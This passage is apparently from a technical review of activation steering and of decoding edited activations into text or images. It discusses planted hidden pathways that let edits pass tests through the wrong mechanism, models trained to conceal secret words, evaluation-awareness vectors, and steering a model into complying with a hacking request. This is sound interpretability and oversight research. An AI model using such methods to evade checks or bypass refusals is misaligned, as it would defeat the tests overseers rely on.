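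They call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, as with the directions that have no effect on the output in Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument. It may still change what a separately trained decoder produces, much as noise that hardly affected search results ruined Morris and colleagues' decoded text. So an edit can be harmless to the network and still produce a misleading decoding.

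Harmful departures activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. In their example, a small network with three units outputs "A" if the units' total is above zero and "B" otherwise. The edit adds the mean difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
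|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A. The first does so only through unit 3, which is off in every natural activation, so we learn little from it about how the network normally recognises A.

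Grant and colleagues then move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations. Unit 3 stops activating and the answer returns to B. They take this as confirmation that the departure from natural activations caused the effect. I don't think the example supports this as well as it seems to. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both edited activations, so moving there also cancels the second edit, which never used unit 3. That point is the average of the two natural A activations, yet the network doesn't classify it as A, which suggests that an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural.

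A hidden pathway undermines the claim that a vector works through the mechanism the model normally uses, but not the claim that the vector makes the model answer A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general test for harmful departures. They also extend their example to show that an edit can have its intended effect in one context and cause a different answer in another, so a test on a few prompts could miss the harm.

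*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, automatically flags edited activations that are far from the natural distribution. It labels them harmful if they have a large effect and harmless if they have a small one. But every successful edit has a large effect, so the label can't distinguish edits that work through the normal mechanism from those that don't.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

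In a real network, nobody knows which successful edits rely on a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit responds to a particular pattern in a layer after the edit. It fires only when the pattern is stronger than it is on any of the benchmark's prompts, so the model behaves normally until someone edits it.

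They made 1,405,500 edits across 928 versions of this setup. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence like "The king from Paris said that", and to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. After each edit, they switched off the planted pathways. If a successful edit then stopped working, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

The distance from an edited activation to the nearest natural one didn't identify wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Two other distance measures did little better overall. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for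 how much natural activations vary in each direction, was inconsistent across models and tasks.

Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking push change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. That is plausible, but the difference also depends on how they built the pathways, which fire just beyond the natural range and have strong effects. A naturally occurring hidden pathway might need a much bigger push.

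Their own test reruns the edited model while keeping each neuron in later layers within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. If an edit gives "she" a lead of 4 logits over "he", the rerun reduces that lead to 1, and a typical natural lead is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. This means that activity outside the natural range contributed as much as a typical natural lead.

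This test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. It largely failed when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also moved each later layer's activations towards nearby natural ones reached 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but only 0.48 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B.

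Edits found by training were especially likely to use the planted pathways. On the gender task, when DAS searched for an edit in a model where a planted pathway could push neurons outside their range, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on planted units. Training favors any edit that gives the right answer, and the planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8% of successful standard edits scored above 1 on the test. Mean-difference vectors are the standard edits closest to ordinary steering, and at most 0.2% of their successes scored above 1, even though Liu and Chen scaled some of the vectors up to five times their original length. They also ran a version of DAS that couldn't use the most important directions. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 2,232 times with a single main direction excluded, and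 none of those successes scored above 1.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with about 30% of restricted DAS's successes in the noun task (49 of 154 in one version) depending on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen call these successes "candidates" because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway, and because later layers may react to the restrictions the test imposes.

So hidden pathways that push single neurons out of range seem to be rare for ordinary edits on simple two-answer tasks. There is much less evidence about whether unusual combinations are rare, because the test mostly misses them. With the same cut-off of 1, it caught 80–94% of planted cases with single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of planted unusual combinations.

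Liu and Chen didn't test decoders that produce text or images, but their setup implies that a decoder given only the edited activation can't show which mechanism the network used. The planted units are in a layer after the edit, so switching them off doesn't change the edited activation. The decoder must therefore give the same output with the units on and off, even when switching them off reverses the model's answer. Close agreement after re-encoding doesn't solve this, since edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism can produce activations close to natural ones. Decoding at a later layer could help, but a decoder trained on natural activations there wouldn't have learned what the unusual activity means.

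### Moving edits back towards natural activations

One remedy is to make the edit more natural. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) do this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* for concepts with a known order, such as the days of the week. They average the activations for each day, fit a smooth curve through the averages and move along the curve. Moving in a straight line could produce a point that represents no day. For example, if two days are at opposite points of a circle, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the point halfway between them is (0, 0), which is not on the circle.

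In Llama 3.1 8B, moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answers through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line made the answers jump, and sometimes made unrelated tokens more likely than any day. Across days, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for steering along a curve to shift the numbers a model predicts.

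Wurgaft and colleagues also decoded edited activations into pictures. They trained a network to predict the next frame of a simple game in which a car has to climb out of a valley, then moved its activation from one car position to another in 20 steps. When they moved the activation along a straight line, the decoded car became blurred or its position ambiguous, and then it jumped to its destination. When they followed the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill. The blur made the problem visible here, but a diffusion decoder would probably have hidden it by drawing a sharp car.

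The straight line and the curve connect the same two averages, so the curve can help only with partial edits, not with a complete switch from Monday to Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues also needed to know the order of the days to fit the curve, and they acknowledge that concepts such as refusal may not have such a simple shape. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to learn the shape from the activations without labels.

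In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) take a more general approach that doesn't need a known order. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from web text, so that it generates activations instead of images. To correct a steered activation, they rescale it, mix it half and half with random noise, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise erases fine detail, which the model replaces with detail typical of natural activations.

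The correction improved the balance between expressing the concept and writing fluently for sparse autoencoder features, persona vectors and positive sentiment. But it also changes unedited activations. Passing natural activations through it raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder. The activations generated for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also still differed measurably from real ones, at a distance of 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations.

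A decoding check should therefore apply the correction to both the original and the edited activation. If P is the correction, h the original activation and h′ the edited one, the check compares dec(P(h′)) with dec(P(h)), using the same random noise for both. Tests of the network's behaviour should also continue from P(h′), so that the decoding and the behaviour both reflect the same edit.

In the toy example, moving (0, 4) to the nearest natural point gives (1.92, 2.56). A decoder would now describe the activation accurately, but the first number is no longer erased, and the fall in the second has become a real side effect. The correction has made the decoding more reliable by replacing the edit with a weaker and less precise one. This is a particular concern for concept erasure, because if natural activations almost always contain some information about gender, a model trained on them may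 put back what the edit removed. Luo, Feng and colleagues tested steering towards concepts but not erasure.

A natural-looking activation at the edit site does not guarantee a natural mechanism, since the planted pathways often worked without a large departure from normal activations there. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen had more success when they penalized unusual activity in later layers during the DAS search for an edit. On the gender task, for pathways that pushed neurons out of range, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred DAS from the directions the model normally uses, the penalty made success rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways.

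## Whether decoding is independent evidence

Suppose a steered model writes more formal answers and a decoder describes the edited activation as "a formal letter". The decoding seems to confirm that the vector carries formality. How much it adds depends on how likely the decoder was to write "formal" if the behavioural result was misleading. The argument for counting the decoding as independent evidence has three premises:

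1. The decoder responds to what is in the activation.
2. The decoder and the edit come from different labels and different model weights.
3. The decoder's errors have different causes from those of the behavioural test.

### What independence is worth

The rates in this example are invented. If the claim about a vector is true, the behavioural test succeeds with probability 0.9. If it is false, the test still succeeds with probability 0.3, perhaps because any large push makes the model's prose stiffer. The decoding confirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. After both tests come out positive, the odds that the claim is true are

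prior odds × P(B | true)/P(B | false) × P(D | B, true)/P(D | B, false),

where B is a behavioural success and D a confirming decoding.

Suppose 1,000 claims are true and 1,000 are false, so the odds that a claim is true start even. The behavioural test succeeds for 900 of the true claims and 300 of the false ones, so the odds for a claim that passes are 3 to 1. If the two tests' errors are independent, decoding then confirms 720 of those 900 true claims and 60 of those 300 false ones. The odds for a claim that passes both are 12 to 1, or a 92% probability of being true.

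Now suppose the decoding wrongly confirms 60% of the false claims that passed the behavioural test. It confirms 180 of the 300, so the odds that a confirmed claim is true are 720 to 180, or 4 to 1. After the behavioural test, the claim was 75% likely to be true, and the decoding raises this only to 80%.

The decoder's overall false-alarm rate can be 20% whether its errors are independent of the behavioural test's or shared with them. If they are shared, 180 of its 200 false alarms fall among the 300 claims the behavioural test got wrong, and 20 among the other 700. The overall rate therefore doesn't show whether the errors are independent. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports one such rate. It gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and checked whether the decoded descriptions indicated that the model had made up its answer. The descriptions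 wrongly indicated this about 1% of the time when the model had made nothing up. That is low, but the rate could be much higher on honest transcripts that look dishonest.

Shared errors also weaken a negative result. If the behavioural test succeeds and the decoding doesn't confirm it, the odds fall to 3 to 4 with independent errors, but only to 3 to 2 with shared ones. Decoding the same activation twenty times averages out the decoder's randomness but doesn't remove any error common to all twenty decodings.

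### Does the decoder respond to the activation?

Some of the best support for treating decoding as independent evidence comes from models trained to conceal a secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained model and decoded the difference into descriptions, which revealed the word for most of the models. The decoder can't have picked the word up from the prompt, because the prompt didn't contain it.

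The evidence is much weaker for facts about the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested two decoders on questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without extra training, while LIT trains the model to answer questions about activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% accuracy and Patchscopes 38%. The plain model also scored 64% when given the question and the original text but no activations. A decoder could therefore get these answers right by recovering the country's name and supplying the currency from its own knowledge.

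To separate the two sources of knowledge, the experimenters trained a target model on facts about invented people and decoded its activations with a model that hadn't learned those facts. When the facts matched the stereotypes for each name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. After the experimenters shuffled the facts among the people, LIT was right 3% of the time, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both decoders scored zero on everything.

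In the opposite arrangement, where only the decoder had learned the made-up facts, LIT still "read" them from the target's activations 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing explains some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The earlier zeros may also have occurred because the target had not yet recalled the facts at the layers the decoders used. Still, a decoder that detects a changed name can add whatever it associates with that name, whether or not the edit changed anything else.

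What a decoder writes also depends on how its training began. Natural language autoencoders learn their first descriptions from another model's guesses, so researchers retrained one for Qwen2.5-7B on guesses they had deliberately spoiled. In one version, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The decoder stopped writing this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. In another version, the guesses expressed a love of Carthage throughout. By the end of training, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed fondness for it.

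In the third version, Claude wrote guesses that were meant to be false, and these left a lasting mark:

| Starting guesses | Variance explained, start → end | Claims about the text that were true, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two decoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one's output contained about ten times as many true claims as the other's. Training removed the Carthage material because it took up space and gave no information about the particular activation. A false claim that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor, so training puts little pressure on the decoder to drop it.

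This is partly because the score depends heavily on the last few words of the text. Even the false guesses usually quoted the final word correctly, and a decoder trained only on the part of each guess about the ending reached 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found something similar with a decoder for Qwen3-8B that takes in twelve neighbouring activations. That decoder explained about 0.8 of the variance, but a reconstructor given the last twelve tokens of the text and no description reached 0.64.

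These were small decoders trained on 20,000 documents. A larger one for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, with 64% of its claims about themes correct. Even a decoder that makes consistent errors could detect a change. If it always describes dogs as cats, and an edit removes the dog, the cat should disappear from the description. We would then correctly conclude that the edit had changed something, but misidentify what it removed.

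### Shared weights and shared labels

Many language-model decoders begin as copies of the model they decode. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives the formula by which an oracle takes in an activation h. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each of them the program replaces the oracle's own activation r with

r + s‖r‖ h/‖h‖,

where s is normally 1. If r = (3, 4) and h = (0, 2), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). This is a steering edit, applied to the oracle. A vector that makes the original model write about birds might make the oracle answer "birds" for the same reason.

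One experimenter tested how closely decoding and behaviour are linked, using an oracle for Gemma 2 9B. Starting from random numbers, the experimenter adjusted a vector until the oracle assigned a probability of over 99% to the model thinking about birds. The experimenter had not yet checked how the vector affected the model's behaviour. Adding it to the model changed a list of five animals from "elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger, penguin" to "sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal, wren".

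Vectors built the same way for sycophancy and fascism also steered the model, but inconsistently. The experimenter estimated that most of the examples showed an effect about 40% of the time. The vector for a male user worked only when subtracted. Nearly all the vectors were almost at right angles to the difference-of-means vectors for the same concepts, with cosine similarities below 0.05.

These vectors show how both tests could mislead in the same way. Someone could cite the confident decoding and the list of five birds as evidence that the bird vector is the direction Gemma normally uses for birds. The claim could still be false, because the search looked for any vector that the oracle would confidently decode as birds. The vector might instead be a second, genuine way in which the model represents birds, and neither test can distinguish between these possibilities.

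The experimenter then searched for a vector that would make the oracle report a concept while changing the model's final-layer activations as little as possible. This also worked for birds: the oracle's confidence was just as high, but the model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, the model's output became incoherent and still included no birds. The result held in three attempts, but the method wasn't reliable for other concepts. A vector can therefore produce a false oracle reading without steering the model, so the two don't share all their errors.

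Decoding with a different model would remove the shared weights, but it often doesn't work. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* used LIT to decode Llama's activations. Accuracy across six kinds of question was 41–84% with Llama as the decoder, but 0–20% with Ministral, a model from another company. An inverter did better. It used T5-Base, a small and much older model, trained on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from single Llama activations. Given only that reconstructed text, Llama named the right currency 44% of the time, compared with 11% for Patchscopes at the same layer. Decoding with separate weights is therefore possible, given enough training.

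Some edits come from the same system that would decode them. Vitenko made steering vectors with the reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's verbalizer would be a poor check on those vectors, because the two parts were trained together. Vitenko also made a difference-of-means vector without the autoencoder, and decoding that vector would be a fairer test.

Labels can overlap less obviously when related models produce them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, one Claude model wrote the passages that the experimenters used to build the steering vectors. Another Claude model wrote the decoder's starting descriptions and did most of the judging of whether the final descriptions mentioned the concept. Suppose the passages about courage were mostly about soldiers. The vector would then partly represent soldiers, the description might mention a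 battle, and a judge with the same associations could count that as a mention of courage. There is no evidence that this happened, but using a judge from another company would be an easy precaution.

### Do the two tests fail together?

Even with separate weights and labels, the behavioral test and the decoder both depend on the edited activation, so they can share an error. For example, a vector meant to represent "this is an evaluation" might actually represent exam formatting. It could then make the model behave as if it were taking an exam and make any good decoder describe one. Both tests would be working properly but would seem to support the wrong claim. A decoder that receives only the edited activation also can't show whether the model then uses its normal mechanism or one of Liu and Chen's planted pathways.

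In other cases the two tests contradict each other. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied difference-of-means vectors for the outputs of single attention heads in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They found vectors that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. One vector, for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B, detected the concept almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97), yet the model's wealth-seeking score was up to 0.5 higher with the vector subtracted than with it added.

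Adding a vector μ to a head's output r always increases the projection on μ:

⟨μ, r + αμ⟩ = ⟨μ, r⟩ + α‖μ‖².

A decoder that detects wealth-seeking by this direction would therefore report more of it at the edit site, while the model became less wealth-seeking.

For three models and five concepts, Torop and colleagues selected 45 such inverted vectors and 45 ordinary ones. They added each vector at several strengths while the model read a question, and measured the projections on the same concept in later heads before the model wrote anything. Ordinary vectors generally increased these projections, and inverted ones reduced them. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82% of the vectors. Using this sign to decide which vectors to reverse improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

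This supports decoding at a later layer, where the reversal would have been visible. It may not be a common problem for text decoders, though, because most of them read the output of a whole layer instead of a single head. For Gemma 3 12B, Torop and colleagues searched both places for vectors with a consistent effect:

| Place | Vectors tested | Effect of at least 0.1: ordinary / inverted | Effect of at least 0.3: ordinary / inverted |
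|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 95 / 85 | 52 / 42 |
| Layer outputs | 91 | 13 / 4 | 9 / 0 |

Inverted vectors were almost as common as ordinary ones among the heads. They were rarer among layer outputs, where none had a large effect. Torop and colleagues didn't use a text decoder, so the mismatch between a decoding and the model's behaviour is an inference from their projections. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that decoding and behavioural tests always fail together, because a decoding at the edit site would be misleading and a behavioural test would reveal the mistake.

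### Does decoding add anything to the transcript?

Another way to test independence is to show someone the model's behaviour and check whether adding decodings improves their predictions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?*, using surprising behaviours found mostly in real conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

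Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions for either target model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

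Opus used the decodings, but they misled it about as much as they helped. The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. In the earlier formula, the decodings had a likelihood ratio close to 1 once Opus had read the transcript.

This is strong evidence against using decodings to explain ordinary behaviour, but edits are different. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same tools do help with models fine-tuned to have a hidden quirk. For these models, simply looking for concepts in the decoding that appear nowhere in the prompt often works. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out in the decoding. An activation edit is more like the hidden quirk, because it can add something that the prompt doesn't contain.

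A model can also answer questions about a text more accurately from decoded descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B did so for almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question when identifying a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. But Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. A decoding that seems to reveal something new may therefore only contain information that a stronger model could infer from the text.

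### The four outcomes

A behavioural test and a decoding together have four possible results. The odds below assume the invented rates from before, even prior odds and independent errors.

| Behaviour changes | Decoding changes | Odds that the claim is true | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12 to 1 | The edit did what was claimed, or both tests share an error |
| Yes | No | 3 to 4 | The decoder misses the edit, or the edit works in some other way |
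| No | Yes | 4 to 7 | The model doesn't use the change, the behavioural test is too narrow, or the decoder is wrong |
| No | No | 1 to 28 | The edit failed, or neither test is sensitive enough |

Both changed on three evaluations in the evaluation-awareness work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Both also changed with the first bird vector, but that agreement is weaker evidence because the decoder helped to choose the edit.

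When Mishra and colleagues steered Llama into complying with a hacking request, the nearest prompt to the edited activations was still the original request, so only the model's behaviour changed. A positive control, in which the input itself is changed, would show how much weight to give the decoder's result when it finds no change.

Cases where only the decoding changed are harder to interpret. On the exam questions, steering changed the descriptions of Claude's activations but not whether the model wrote about being tested, though that is a narrow test of behaviour. A decoding could also be correct even if behaviour did not change, because two of the models Shih and colleagues studied did not use a plus or minus sign that their activations contained. With the second bird vector, the oracle was wrong. Decoding the activations at a later token, where the vector was never added, would help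 separate these explanations, since a vector the model does not use should leave little trace there.

There is no clear published case of an edit that changed neither, probably because researchers tend to drop edits that fail, such as the xylophone vector.

The table also shows only whether something changes. Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors would count as a change in both columns even though the changes go in opposite directions, so researchers should also record the direction.

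### Side effects nobody thought to test

Shared errors reduce the value of a decoding mainly when it repeats a behavioural test that the edit has already passed. Suppose a formality vector also makes a model more inclined to give legal advice, and nobody has scored its answers for that. The decoding would then not duplicate any behavioural result, and even a poor decoder could help. If it mentioned law for only one in ten edited activations, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in twenty activations would be 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

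The researcher would also see many meaningless oddities, including some in the no-edit reconstructions. But a decoding only has to suggest a side effect to test, not prove it. The researcher can then run a behavioural test with new prompts and a separate judge. If the lead is false, the only harm is one unnecessary test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used decoding this way on an unedited model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language, often before anything in the prompt indicated it. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

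Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical of this defence. They described the behaviour in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, including this one, without giving the causes. Opus could guess each cause from the description alone. This is a fair objection to the claim that finding those causes required decoding, although Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have given hints without meaning to.

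The objection is weaker for an unnoticed side effect, because there is no strange behaviour to describe. Opus could still guess likely side effects from the name of the edit, or read steered and unsteered answers side by side and list every difference. Decoding has to do better than this open-ended reading of behaviour, which needs no decoder. To compare the two directly, experimenters could plant side effects in edits, give one group of readers the answers and another the decodings, and count how many side effects each group found.

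## Edits with unintended side effects

Researchers have found most known side effects of activation edits by scoring the edited model's text or images, not by decoding its activations, so whether decoding would have revealed them is largely a matter of judgement. It depends on the kind of side effect. Decoded text could plausibly show that a vector for one political topic also carries another, but it is much harder to see how it could show that a model has become worse at multiplication.

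### Related concepts that change too

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure side effects across many edits. The researchers took 29 sparse autoencoder features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet and added each one at a range of strengths. At strengths between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on exam questions. Within that range, strengthening a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but also anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration changed those anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

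Editing some features worked better. Strengthening "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Unintended side effects may not be specific to activation edits, since Anthropic found in a preliminary comparison that changing the prompt was about as imprecise.

Decoding might have helped with the anti-abortion feature. If the edited activations had decoded into texts about conservative politics in general, someone would have had a reason to test the edit on questions about immigration. Decoding would probably have helped less with age bias, because a decoded text about prejudice doesn't show whether the model now relies on stereotypes more or less when it answers. Feature names have the same weakness, because they describe the texts in which a feature is active, not what happens when someone strengthens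 it.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on a much larger scale. They defined 67 behaviours, such as taking the initiative, being concise and admitting uncertainty, and made a difference-of-means vector for each. They tested two Gemma models and one Qwen model, and 47 to 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. They added each of these vectors at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They fitted a line to each behaviour's scores and measured a side effect as the change along that line between the weakest and the strongest steering.

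The average vector clearly changed 22 to 33 of the other 66 behaviours, depending on the model. A typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Some vectors changed far fewer other behaviours than others did. In the smaller Gemma model, the vector for initiative changed 36, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

Steering is less chaotic than these counts make it seem. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation, with the model becoming either more elaborate, offering more initiative, explanation and step-by-step help, or more terse. Many of the "side effects" are therefore the same change of style appearing in many scores. Changes in length explain at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern is not just longer or shorter answers. The scores are also uncertain. A second language model agreed closely with the first,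 but human raters reproduced the ordering on only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

Overlap between directions explains little of the variation in side effects. If overlap were the only cause, as in the earlier toy example, pushing along s would raise t exactly as much as pushing along t raises s. Ong and colleagues found many pairs without this symmetry. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. The cosine similarity of two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

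Raj also found that similarity was a poor guide to side effects, but the side effects were much smaller. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for quick rewards, using vectors a fifth as long as a typical activation. Steering one behaviour changed the probability of answers that showed another by an average of 3.6 percentage points at one depth in the network and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths. The two sets of results are probably compatible, because Raj used two-choice questions about fairly distinct behaviours, while Ong and colleagues scored free text for many related ones, where a change of style can affect dozens of scores at once.

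Some side effects may come from the examples used to make a vector. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, rebuilt difference-of-means vectors using only the sparse autoencoder features that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. With the best of four settings, the rebuilt vectors steered Llama-3.1-8B more successfully than the originals for five of six behaviours. This is weak evidence, since each test had only 50 prompts and the experiment didn't measure side effects. But if a vector carries unrelated material from its examples, decoding is well suited to finding it. For instance, the capital-to-country vector made from Paris and France left traces of France in the descriptions.

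Hao et al. looked for unexpected changes without using a list of behaviours or a decoder. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), they strengthened a feature for French in a small Gemma model and measured how well the model predicted a random sample of texts. Its predictions improved most on a French text and worsened most on a Dutch one. A single Dutch text doesn't establish a general effect on Dutch, but it suggests a side effect to test.

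A combined score can hide side effects even when the underlying data show them. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. In models that had only been pretrained, the edit suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and the aggregate scores concealed this. For example, a score that combines relevance and fairness would improve if a model gave fewer irrelevant answers. Reporting stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and irrelevant answers separately would reveal the problem more directly than decoding.

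### Turning motorcycles into horses

An image generator already outputs a picture, so anyone can see an edit's side effects without training a decoder, as long as they use prompts that reveal them. Gaintseva and colleagues edited the activations of SDXL, a text-to-image model, to turn horses into motorcycles. The switching formula worked on prompts for horses, but it also produced horses when the prompt was for motorcycles.

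The table shows how well the pictures matched each word, using a score based on CLIP:

| Edit | Horse prompt: "horse" | Horse prompt: "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompt: "horse" | Motorcycle prompt: "motorcycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Switching formula | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

The reversal follows from the formula. Suppose the first number in an activation represents horses and the second motorcycles. The direction between them is roughly s = (0.71, −0.71), and reflecting an activation along s swaps its two numbers. This turns a horse at (4, 0) into a motorcycle at (0, 4), but it also turns motorcycles into horses.

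MidSteer, the team's own method, transfers only the horse component. If a is the direction that correlates with horses and b the one that correlates with motorcycles, then for standardised activations the edit is

h + (⟨h,a⟩/‖a‖²)(b − a).

With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the horse at (4, 0) still moves to (0, 4). The motorcycle at (0, 4) has no horse component, so it doesn't move. If a and b were not orthogonal, the motorcycle would move a little too.

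MidSteer also changed pictures of other animals less than the switching formula did. Gaintseva and colleagues compared pictures from the edited and unedited models using FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images. For cows, the distance was 42.7 with the switching formula and 23.9 with MidSteer, and for dogs it was 28.6 and 20.7. But pictures of legislators changed slightly more with MidSteer, with a distance of 27.2, compared with 24.6 for the switching formula.

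Each method edits activations by multiplying them by a fixed matrix and adding a constant. Developers can therefore build either edit into the model's weights and get the same pictures, with the same side effects. The edit would then apply for every user, whether they asked for a horse or a motorcycle.

The team tested a similar edit, meant to replace toxicity with helpfulness, on Llama 2 7B Chat. At the highest strength in their main results, ordinary steering failed to reduce toxicity, and the score for writing about four unrelated concepts fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. MidSteer cut the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the score for unrelated concepts almost unchanged at 8.48, but it didn't raise the helpfulness score, which stayed at 0.117.

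Someone who decoded only horse prompts would have missed the motorcycle problem, even with a perfect decoder, because the edited horse activations look like a success. Checks for side effects should therefore include inputs that already have the desired concept, just as a male-to-female edit needs testing on biographies of women.

### Losses of general ability

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a small model, Phi-3 Mini, to refuse more unsafe requests. They found a feature that was active during a refusal and held it at a fixed strength while the model ran. At a strength of 12, refusals of unsafe requests on one benchmark rose from 58% to 96%. The model also became much worse at answering unrelated questions:

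| Strength of the feature | Exam questions (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

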